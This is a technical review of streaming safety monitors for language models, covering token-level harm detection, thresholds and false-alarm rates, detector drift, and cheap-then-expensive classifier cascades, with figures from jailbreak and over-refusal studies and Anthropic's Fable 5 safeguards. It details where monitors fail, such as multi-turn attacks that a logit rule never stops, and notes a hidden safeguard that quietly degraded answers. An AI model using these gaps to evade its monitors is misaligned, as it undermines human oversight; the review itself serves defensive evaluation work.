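Studies of harmful-content monitors usually measure how long before the end of the response a warning comes. *From Judgment to Interference* introduced a streaming content monitor, a separate language model with up to 7 billion parameters that reads the prompt and the response as text. It was trained on the 29,000 labelled exchanges in FineHarm. The monitor classifies each new token and stops the response once it has labelled *k* tokens harmful, with *k* chosen between 1 and 10 using validation data.

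The largest version of the monitor caught 97.2% of harmful responses and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. More than a third of the harmless responses in FineHarm answer harmful prompts, so the monitor could not have done this well just by flagging harmful prompts. An ordinary classifier of the same size, trained only on complete responses, wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when run once at the end and 36.8% when run after every token. It had not learned to classify unfinished text, and each extra check could produce another false alarm.

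The streaming monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of the text on average, and it stopped over 80% of them within the first 30%. The harm may already have begun by then. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 21 sentences, 46% of them harmful, and the harmful words are spread fairly evenly. The first 18% of such a response would therefore contain almost four sentences, one or two of them harmful. This rough estimate from averages suggests that the alarm usually comes after the harm begins.

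FineHarm has the token labels needed to check whether the warning comes before the harm, but, as De Negri and colleagues point out, the study reports only how much of the response the monitor read. In one example, a response explains that poaching is illegal, then turns with "However" to a step-by-step guide. The monitor reacts to "However", which looks like anticipation, but one example does not show how often this happens. Waiting for more harmful tokens before raising the alarm delays it. As the number required, *k*, increased, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

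Other monitors read the generating model's own activations. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a module with 20 million parameters that keeps a running memory of signs of risk and updates it at every token. This adds about 0.4 milliseconds per token. The module was tested on prompts from two safety test sets, with a single flagged token enough to flag the whole response. Its F1 was 0.83 on WildGuard and 0.92 on S-Eval.

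In a separate test on WildGuard, Kelp lowered the share of harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0%. The test replaced each entire flagged response with a refusal, so an alarm on the last token counted as much as one on the first. A server that shows each token immediately would expose more harm than the 2.0% reflects. The main results include F1 and a small fall in a general helpfulness score, from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10, but no false-alarm rate.

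### What a monitor learns to predict

A monitor's ability to warn early depends partly on its training labels. Li and colleagues had labels only for complete responses, so they trained Kelp to score the first ten tokens as harmless and the last ten according to the response's label. In between, the training favours scores that change little and do not fall. This made token-by-token alarms much more stable. Without it, Kelp's F1 on WildGuard was 0.84 when judged by the last token but only 0.51 when any token could raise an alarm. However, the monitor also learns not to raise alarms at the start of every response, where the harm often begins.

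Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn to predict, from each partial response, whether the finished response will be labeled harmful. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks a neutral opening such as "The" as unsafe whenever a harmful response begins with it. Their own method, StreamGuard, avoids this by giving a neutral opening a high harm forecast only if most sampled continuations are harmful.

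The gain from forecasting was fairly small. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard with the strict setting of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which detects harm instead of forecasting it. "On time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The last column gives the share of harmless responses flagged in a test set worded like harmful requests.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
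|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard's advantage came from missing fewer harmful responses, while its share of late alarms was about the same. It may also have raised alarms earlier within the opening sentence, but the "on time" measure would not show this. Training on the worst of the sampled continuations instead of the average raised the on-time share to 95.1% and the false-alarm rate to 6.8%. Some of the apparent ability to predict harm therefore comes from raising alarms more readily.

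*AERIC* (2026) forecasts near-term harm from the generating model's hidden states, combines the forecast with a score that accounts for the prompt, and smooths the result over successive tokens. It targets dialogue in which the harm is implicit. After training on explicit harm, it ranked implicit cases better than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

On sets of harmful requests, *AERIC* could raise an alarm before the response ended, which is a weaker result than raising one before the harm began. The paper also lists the alarms' sensitivity to calibration as a remaining problem, so a threshold that works in one application may not work in another.

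### Using a forecast to cancel false alarms

A forecast can also reduce false alarms. A guard that has processed only "how to overdose" may stop a response that goes on to explain how to prevent an overdose. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check to a small text-based guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B. When the guard flags a token, a second version of the same model predicts a summary of the rest of the response, reasons about it and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are unsafe.

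The team measured over-refusal, the share of sensitive but harmless requests that end in an unnecessary refusal, as judged by GPT-5. The average over four test sets fell from 28.4% with the original guard to 7.2% when monitoring GPT-4o, and from 19.4% to 9.4% when monitoring DeepSeek-R1. Most of the improvement came from the second check, since GPT-4o's rate was 28.7% without it. The second check hardly weakened the protection, as jailbreaks of GPT-4o succeeded 12.0% of the time without it and 12.5% with it.

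These are good results on difficult harmless requests, but the second check cannot make an alarm earlier because it starts only after the first guard has flagged a token. The response continues while the check runs. If the check writes 150 tokens at three times the speed of the chat model, the response grows by 50 tokens before the system can stop it. Wang and colleagues report total running time and rates of successful attacks, which do not show whether the system stopped a response before the harm began.

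### Stopping after five tokens

The earliest of these alarms comes from a rule that reads the model's output scores for the first few tokens. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, compare two fixed word lists. One suggests compliance, with entries such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and the other suggests refusal, with entries such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". At each token, they average the ten highest logits from each list and subtract:

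*S*(*t*) = mean compliance logit − mean refusal logit

If the averages are 14 and 11, *S* is 3, which favors compliance. The rule stops the response and substitutes a refusal if *S* has not fallen below zero within the first five tokens. It needs no training, but it uses the last layer's output, so the warning comes early in the response but not from an intermediate layer.

The researchers tested the rule with 60 harmful prompts for each combination of four models and three attacks. Overall, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.6% to 13.1%. The effect depended heavily on the attack (see table).

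| Attack | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request inside nested fiction | 55% → 8% | 80% → 0% | 58% → 5% | 38% → 0% |
| Optimized suffix | 8% → 2% | 57% → 53% | 77% → 8% | 33% → 12% |
| Manipulation over several turns | 5% → 5% | 5% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 18% → 18% |

The rule stopped none of the successful multi-turn attacks. In each, refusal words must have taken the lead within five tokens, even though the model went on to comply. A negative *S* therefore does not reliably indicate refusal.

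The false alarms also suggest that the rule partly recognizes the wrapper. It stopped 0% of plain harmless requests but 46.0% of harmless requests inside the same wrappers as the attacks. The 0% is a little puzzling, because a plain harmless question gives the model no obvious reason to favour refusal words. Park and colleagues note that the sign of *S* on harmless prompts depends more on format than on safety, which may explain it. A version that also requires an indication of harm before the first token still stopped 12.6% of the wrapped harmless requests.

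Reading five tokens also added less information about an attack's success than it first appears. Over all 720 harmful prompts, the AUROC for separating successful attacks from failed ones was 0.680 for *S* before the first token and 0.771 for its average over the first five. When the researchers computed AUROC separately for each of the 12 combinations of model and attack, the averages were 0.705 and 0.717. Most of the gain in the pooled figure thus reflects differences between the combinations. These averages are noisy, though, because two combinations had only three successful attacks.

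### The missing measurement for harmful content

A response rarely contains anything dangerous in its first five tokens, so this rule probably acts before the harm begins in most cases. But Park and colleagues did not mark where the harm began, and they did not set the threshold to keep false alarms under a chosen limit. Kavumba and colleagues used responses labelled with where the harm began, but they counted alarms before and during the first unsafe sentence together, and they measured false alarms at a default threshold.

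De Negri and colleagues reviewed this literature and found no evaluation that credits alarms raised before a labelled onset at a fixed false-alarm rate. They leave harmful content to future work. The closest agent study they describe, PreAct-Bench, cuts off an agent's record before the first openly unethical step and has a monitor predict whether such a step will follow. It uses equal numbers of ethical and unethical records and sets no limit on false alarms. Other agent studies fix the false-alarm rate but label only whether a run failed, so they measure lead time from the end of the run.

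Much of the data for such a test already exists. FineHarm's test portion should contain roughly 1,300 harmful and 1,600 harmless responses, and its validation portion about as many, which is enough to set a threshold at a 5% budget. Its token labels are noisy, but a researcher could use the sentence labels instead. Finding harmful responses that begin harmlessly is harder. In the benchmark used by Kavumba and colleagues, only about 73 of the 813 harmful responses had a harmless sentence before the first unsafe one.

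## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Someone has to choose the threshold above which a score from a lens or probe raises an alarm. Harmful exchanges are rare on most services, so a detector that wrongly flags just 1% of harmless exchanges will still be wrong in most of its alarms. These errors matter more if an alarm triggers a refusal, which denies a harmless user the whole answer, than if it only adds a line to a log, which doesn't affect the user.

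### Why most alarms are false

Take a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a detector that catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. This share is the detector's precision:

precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the base rate (the share of exchanges that are harmful), *D* is the detection rate, and *F* is the false-alarm rate per exchange.

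| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Better detection hardly helps. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges at a 1% false-alarm rate would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

A detector's precision is lower on real traffic than on a test set, because harmful examples make up a much larger share of the test set. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) includes 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, so about one prompt in six is an attack. A detector that catches 98% of these attacks and flags 1% of the harmless prompts has a precision of 95%. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, its precision at the same two rates would be about 1%. The team therefore compares detectors at false-alarm rates as low as 0.1%.

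### Choosing the threshold

A developer can set the threshold in five steps:

1. Decide what an alarm will do, and whether to count alarms per token, response or conversation.
2. Score harmful and harmless validation cases, and record the detection and false-alarm rates at several thresholds.
3. Multiply these rates by the expected numbers of harmful and harmless cases.
4. Work out how many extra false alarms each extra catch costs, and lower the threshold only while that price is worth paying.
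5. Fix the threshold and check it on new data.

The table shows the fourth step for the same million exchanges, with invented but plausible detection rates.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Middle | 85 | 1,000 | 36 |
| Loose | 95 | 10,000 | 900 |

Going from the middle threshold to the loose one makes sense only if missing a harmful exchange is at least as bad as 900 false alarms. That is probably true for working instructions for a nerve agent, even if every false alarm ends in a refusal, but it clearly isn't true for rude language.

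If the score is a calibrated probability *p*, there is a shortcut. Let a miss cost *M* and a false alarm cost *C*. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If *M* = 900*C*, the threshold is 1/901, or about 0.11%. A developer may therefore have good reason to act on alarms even when nearly all of them are false. But few detectors are well calibrated at such small probabilities, so setting the threshold by counting errors on validation data is safer.

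The "caught" column should count only harm the alarm prevents. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, most of the attacks the filter blocked would have failed anyway. Counting those as catches would make a loose threshold look more useful than it is.

### How false alarms add up over a response

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to make a mistake. If each check on harmless text has a false-alarm rate *f* and the errors are independent, the rate for a response of *n* tokens is

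1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.01% and *n* = 500, 4.9% of harmless responses would trigger a false alarm. For 5,000-token responses, the share is 39%. To limit false alarms to 0.1% of harmless 500-token responses, *f* would have to be about 0.0002%, or one token in 500,000.

Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context. Suppose the per-token rate is still 0.01%, but a false flag on one token has an 80% chance of continuing on the next. False flags then come in runs of five on average, and only about 1% of 500-token responses contain one. The amount of clustering is hard to guess, so a developer should measure the rate per response directly. The responses used should be as long as those the service produces, because a threshold set on short chats will raise too many alarms on long ones.

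Requiring several consecutive flags is a common way to reduce false alarms. With the clustered errors above, requiring three in a row only cuts the share of harmless responses flagged from about 1% to 0.64%, and requiring ten cuts it to 0.13%. The rule would work better if errors were independent, because three false flags in a row would then almost never happen.

The rule also delays correct alarms. If the monitor flags each harmful token independently with 90% probability, getting three flags in a row takes 3.7 tokens on average, and getting ten in a row takes about 19. The harm often begins in the first sentence, so a 19-token delay could use up all the available warning unless the server holds those tokens back.

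Smoothing involves the same trade-off. With a running average that keeps 90% of its previous value and adds 10% of the newest score, a single false score of 1 raises the average from 0 to only 0.1. But when real harm begins and every score is 1, the average takes seven tokens to pass 0.5. Smoothing also lowers the peaks on harmless text, which allows a lower threshold. A fair comparison therefore sets the smoothed and unsmoothed monitors to the same false-alarm rate per response, and either could be faster.

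### What a false alarm costs

Logging affects the user least, but someone has to read the log. At two minutes per alarm, 10,000 false alarms take 333 hours to review, and 1,000 take 33. Logging also doesn't stop the exchange that raised the alarm. A second automatic check takes computing time and may add a short delay, but a harmless user never notices an alarm that the check dismisses. The first detector can then have a much higher false-alarm rate, which is the idea behind a cascade of detectors.

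A false alarm matters more when it switches the user to a weaker model, as it does with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Separate classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs. At launch, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, which Anthropic considers a far better experience than a refusal.

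Anthropic also offers a later version, Fable 5.1, to vetted organizations with looser safeguards under the name Mythos, and comparing the two gives an idea of how much false alarms lower performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that, in Anthropic's own results, cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench by 5.1 points, on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

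One false alarm can also affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file or search result can also trigger them.

Switching to the weaker model protects people only if that model is less dangerous in practice. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

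A refusal deprives the user of the whole answer, and it can do more harm in automated work. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from June 2026, received blocks as error messages and warns that one such error can halt a job shared among several AI agents.

As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output in biology and two other categories, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. It does not charge for such requests in the remaining categories, which include cybersecurity.

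Hidden actions do a further kind of harm, because a user who doesn't know about a false alarm can't object to it. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that made the model less useful for developing frontier language models without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and notes that Anthropic replaced it with a visible switch to Opus 4.8 within 48 hours. By rate alone, the hidden safeguard would have looked like a smaller problem than the visible filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* nevertheless called it the damaging part, and found the visible filters quite sensitive but defensible.

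### The safety margin on Claude Fable

Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold for Fable 5's classifiers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they block some requests that are probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" was larger than in any earlier launch. With a larger margin, the classifiers miss fewer attacks, and a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them tends to unlock something harmless.

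At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct alarms as well as false ones, and it is hard to compare with other figures because it counts sessions. If each session had 20 requests, and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering the safeguards, they would trigger in 4.9% of sessions.

In the anonymous test, Fable 5 received 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Its safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

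| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% is of little use because it depends on how many biology questions the tester chose to include. The rates by subject are more useful, but the samples are small enough that even 0 of 45 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

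Most of these blocks were also intentional. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model for other uses sooner. Biology students were therefore denied answers mostly because of the policy, not because the classifier misapplied it. Counting false alarms caused by policy separately from those caused by detector errors helps, because a developer fixes the first kind by changing the rules and the second by improving the detector.

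Security researchers also complained. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, told TechCrunch that asking Fable to write secure code was enough to get the weaker model, and that the trigger seemed to be based on keywords (The Context, 2026). The 15 unblocked computer-security questions are evidence against a simple keyword filter, although an exam question differs from a coding request. The complaint seems fair by Anthropic's own standards, because the company's published list of cybersecurity uses classes secure coding and debugging as benign, and any block in that category is probably a false positive. By contrast, Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.

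The safeguards have changed several times since the launch:

| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | New cybersecurity classifier | Blocks a reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but flags more harmless coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model over biology |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with a wider cybersecurity margin | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch |
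| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that blocks for Fable 5.2 fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. These figures give only the change in the number of blocks, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them. A developer can reduce blocks just by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more harm. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the classifiers have become better at distinguishing harmful from harmless uses. The August update involved more than a new threshold, since Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in more detail and then retrained it on new data.

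### Which harmless data to calibrate on

The false-alarm rate depends on which harmless cases the developer measures it on. At least three groups need their own figure: ordinary traffic, hard negatives and specialist users. In this invented example, the average is acceptable and the treatment of specialists is not:

| Group | Share of harmless traffic | False-alarm rate | Share of all false alarms |
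|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 97% | 0.05% | 13% |
| Hard negatives | 2.5% | 5% | 33% |
| Specialists | 0.5% | 40% | 54% |

The overall false-alarm rate is 0.37%, but an overall rate can hide a larger effect on some users. *Claude Fable 5*, by the security firm CovertSwarm, argues that most office workers will hardly notice Anthropic's figure of 5%, but that for people in security "that 5% is the job".

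The ordinary traffic used to count false alarms should come from the service, in its real mix of languages, lengths and tasks. This requires storing conversations, which reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some independent evaluators withheld their private test prompts because of this policy.

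Real traffic also contains some attacks, which can distort the threshold if they are labeled harmless. Piet and colleagues took harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They checked 1,200 suspicious prompts by hand and found 54 jailbreaks. They were left with 19,650 harmless prompts, on which a 0.1% limit allows about 20 false alarms. If the 54 jailbreaks had stayed in the "harmless" set with high scores, they would have used up the whole allowance, and the threshold would have been too high to catch many of them. Developers should therefore have people check the highest-scoring "harmless" cases before setting the threshold.

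The entropy-based detector collapsed on hard negatives, which is a reason to always include them. Anthropic's list of benign cybersecurity uses would be a good source of them. It includes log analysis, reverse engineering of malware, and questions about old vulnerabilities.

Specialists are a harder case because their requests may be identical to an attacker's. No threshold on the text can then separate the two, but information about the user can. At a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, 49% of alarms are correct in a group where one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, but only 0.1% are correct where one in a million is. This is a reason to use different thresholds for different groups. Anthropic considers signals of trust in an account when it screens requests to Opus 5 and 5.5, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations in cybersecurity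 and biomedicine to apply for Mythos. However, an attacker may steal or fake a trusted identity.

Each group also needs enough data. With 10,000 harmless prompts and a true rate of 0.1%, one expects ten false alarms. Observing exactly ten is compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. (Formal guarantees need sample sizes like those worked out earlier for early exit.)

### How detectors age

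A threshold that works today may not work in six months, because both attackers and ordinary users change what they write. Piet and colleagues measured the effect of this change using prompts from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks from the prompt text. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed without retraining rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

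They then retrained the detector every week, using either human labels or labels from the previous week's detector. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period.

| Detector | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

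In the last month, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector without retraining caught 94.5%, while the self-labelled one still caught 99.7%. Retraining once a month did just as well.

Surprisingly, a detector can keep itself up to date without human labels. The team attributes this to jailbreaks changing slowly, so that each week's detector could still recognize most of the new ones. The method failed when it started with only one week of human-labelled data. In that case, the self-labelled detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly less than the 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained, and it could not reach a 0.1% false-alarm rate at all.

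The team also tested a setup closer to a probe, freezing the Llama model and training only a small classifier on top. Retraining this classifier on its own labels lowered detection at 1% false alarms from 96.4% to 95.6%, while retraining it on human labels raised detection to 99.9%. The frozen model's activations therefore contained enough information to detect the new attacks, but the classifier's own labels were not good enough to learn from. Anyone who maintains a probe should probably budget for fresh human labels.

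Self-labelling also can't help with a completely new kind of attack, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label. On two automated attacks absent from the data, the self-labelled detector caught only 10% (AutoDAN) and 14% (GCG's optimized suffixes) of the prompts that produced harmful output.

A second method from the same team did better, catching 51% and 79%. When a response looks harmful, the method replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and counts how many kinds of harm the model now produces. If it produces five or more, the method treats the rest of the prompt as a general-purpose jailbreak. The method needs a finished response, so it is too slow to give an early warning, but it can find new attacks to add to the training data. Its false-alarm rate was 1%, so people should check what it finds.

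The dataset probably makes ageing look milder than it is. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks come from only 76 templates, which the team sampled according to their popularity on a website. The team also assumed that attackers did not try to evade the detector.

### When a model update requires recalibration

A monitor that reads activations needs recalibration after every change to the model's weights, even a small round of fine-tuning. Suppose the scores on harmless text follow a bell curve and the threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If an update raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 0.48%. The AUROC would not change, because scores on harmful text would rise by the same amount, so a developer who checked only AUROC would miss the problem. Compressing the weights or changing the system prompt can also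 shift the scores.

Updating the language model can change the error rates of a text-only guard on real traffic, even though the guard still gives the same text the same score. This is because the new model writes different responses and may comply with different requests.

Sometimes the threshold should change even though the detector works as well as before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes Fable 5.1's wider safety margin to the model being better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. A missed harmful output does more harm when the model is more capable, so it is worth accepting more false alarms to catch each additional one.

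To notice such changes, a developer can keep a fixed set of harmless prompts from each group and generate new responses to them with every new version. The live alarm rate is also useful. A service with a million exchanges a day and a 0.1% alarm rate expects 1,000 alarms, give or take about 32 by chance, so a day with 1,200 needs an explanation. If the rate on the fixed set has also risen, the model or the detector has changed. Otherwise, the traffic has changed, and someone should read a sample of the new alarms to see whether they come from attackers or from a new group of harmless users.

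## Building a cascade of cheap and expensive detectors

A cascade runs a detector that needs little computation on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a detector that needs more, so a false alarm in the first stage leads to some extra computation instead of a refusal. When Anthropic tested such a system on a month of real traffic, a probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the complete system refused 0.05%.

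### A design from face detection

A face detector checks about 50,000 overlapping regions in a typical image, and almost none contains a face. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that chains 38 classifiers, starting with very simple ones, and drops a region as soon as one classifier rejects it. The whole chain uses 6,061 features, each a comparison of brightness between neighbouring rectangles, but on a standard test set the detector computed only about 10 per region. This made it roughly 15 times faster than one of the best earlier systems.

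Viola and Jones could set the threshold of a two-feature classifier low enough to keep every face in their validation data while still rejecting 60% of the other regions. Accepting the remaining 40% would make it useless as a face detector on its own, but as the first stage of a cascade it removes more than half of the work and takes about 60 processor instructions to run.

A follow-up paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, calls such a classifier a pre-filter and argues that it needs a very high detection rate more than a low overall error. The paper therefore changes the training to penalize missed faces more heavily than false alarms. In a small test at 99% detection, this cut false alarms by about 20%.

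Viola and Jones's test set contained 507 faces among 75 million image regions, or about one in 148,000, and harmful exchanges may be similarly rare on a chat service. Later stages have a harder task than the first, and Viola and Jones trained each of them on regions that the earlier stages had wrongly accepted. The second stage of a safety monitor likewise receives mostly harmless text that resembles harmful text, so its error rate measured on ordinary traffic will be lower than its error rate in use.

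### Cost and recall

If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first escalates a share *e* of all exchanges, the average cost is

cost = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

When harm is rare, nearly everything the first stage escalates is harmless, so *e* is almost the same as its false-alarm rate.

In the simplest cascade, an exchange triggers an alarm only if both stages flag it. The detection rate (or recall) *D* and the false-alarm rate *F* are therefore products:

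*D* = *D*₁ · *D*₂ and *F* = *F*₁ · *F*₂

Here *D*₂ and *F*₂ are the second stage's detection and false-alarm rates on the exchanges that reach it. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and flags 5% of harmless ones, and the second catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade then catches 93.1% of all harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of all harmless ones. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, about 16% of the cascade's alarms are correct, compared with 0.2% of the first stage's.

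A perfect second stage would raise the detection rate only to 98%. The other 2% never reach it, so a first-stage miss is final.

The second stage can lose harmful cases too. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a cascade on the commands that an AI agent sends to its tools. A small text classifier took about 4 milliseconds per command and caught every malicious one, but it also flagged 16.35% of the harmless ones. Adding a language model as a judge cut the false-alarm rate to 1.73%, at a cost of 520 milliseconds per call. One smaller judge dismissed two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged, so adding it lowered detection. (The classifier's perfect score is weak evidence in itself, because every malicious command in the test was the same one in a different conversation.)

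A slow second stage also reduces the warning time. At the speed Kavumba and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model would write about 53 tokens during a 520-millisecond check. If the server holds those tokens back until the check finishes, the delay affects only users whose exchanges the first stage escalates.

When the second stage is a language model, *c*₂ depends on how many tokens it reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if a monitor rereads the whole text at every check, the number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the text's length. With a check every 100 tokens, it reads 5,500 tokens for a 1,000-token response and 505,000 for a 10,000-token one. Reasoning before each verdict also multiplies the number of tokens it writes by 10 to 100 or more. Prompt caching, which stores intermediate results for text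 the monitor has already read, avoids most of the rereading.

### Anthropic's production cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic developed a cascade to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's previous system used separate classifiers for prompts and responses. The new one uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates each response together with its prompt because some harmful responses look innocent alone. In tests by people paid to find jailbreaks, the exchange classifier was more robust than the two separate classifiers, but it used 50% more compute.

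The team then put a smaller exchange classifier in front, at about a third of the cost of the main one. It escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the main classifier's cost as 1, the formula gives

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, as the paper reports, so reducing the second stage's compute would have saved little. The team replaced the first stage with a linear probe on the protected model's own activations, which adds almost no compute. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction the paper reports.

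One of the reported savings fits the formula less well. Updating the main classifier alone cut compute by a factor of 3, and the first cascade brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4. The added stage therefore cut compute by a factor of 1.8, while the formula predicts 2.3. Rounding in the published inputs could account for much of the difference.

The table compares the four systems. A serious jailbreak here is a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

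| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are well established, but the improvement in robustness from the third row to the fourth is not. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and five in 569,000 on the one before. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about half the time. The final system therefore seems at least roughly as robust as its predecessor, with an eighth of the computation. Anthropic puts the final system's total overhead at about 1% of the computation for Claude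 Opus 4 traffic.

### Training a probe for unfinished responses

In their main experiments, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one long vector. The probe has to score the text after every token, but they had labels only for complete exchanges, so they changed the training in two ways.

The first is logit smoothing, which averages the scores of the last 16 tokens during training instead of judging each token's raw score. During use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs to store only one number. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer ones made the probe worse.

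The second change is a weighted loss. If *z*(*t*) is the smoothed score at position *t*, that position's error counts in proportion to

exp(*z*(*t*) / τ)

where τ is a fixed temperature, set to 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has only two positions, a harmless opening with a score of −4 and a harmful passage with a score of 2. Because the whole exchange has the label "harmful", the opening has a large error, 4.02, and the passage a small one, 0.13. An ordinary average would be 2.07, and training would push the opening's score up. With the weights, the opening counts for 0.2% and the passage for 99.8%, which gives a loss of only 0.14. The probe can go on treating the opening as harmless.

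If the same two scores came from a harmless exchange, the second position would have an error of 2.13 and would again get nearly all the weight. Training therefore penalizes confident false alarms heavily, which is appropriate when a single alarm ends the response.

This answers the objection by Kavumba and colleagues that Constitutional Classifiers learn to mark neutral openings as unsafe, but it also means that the probe learns to detect harm once it appears rather than forecast it. The tests counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point in the response, so they don't show whether the classifier gave a warning before the harm began.

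The team set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract weapons information. Both changes helped, and the combination worked best. The probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger, which the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a serious weakness in a standalone monitor for weapons information but tolerable in a first stage.

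The probe did best when it read all layers, letting through about 1.4% of attacks, and consistently did worse with fewer. Because the system reads every layer, it can't give a warning until the last one has run.

### What the refusal rate counts

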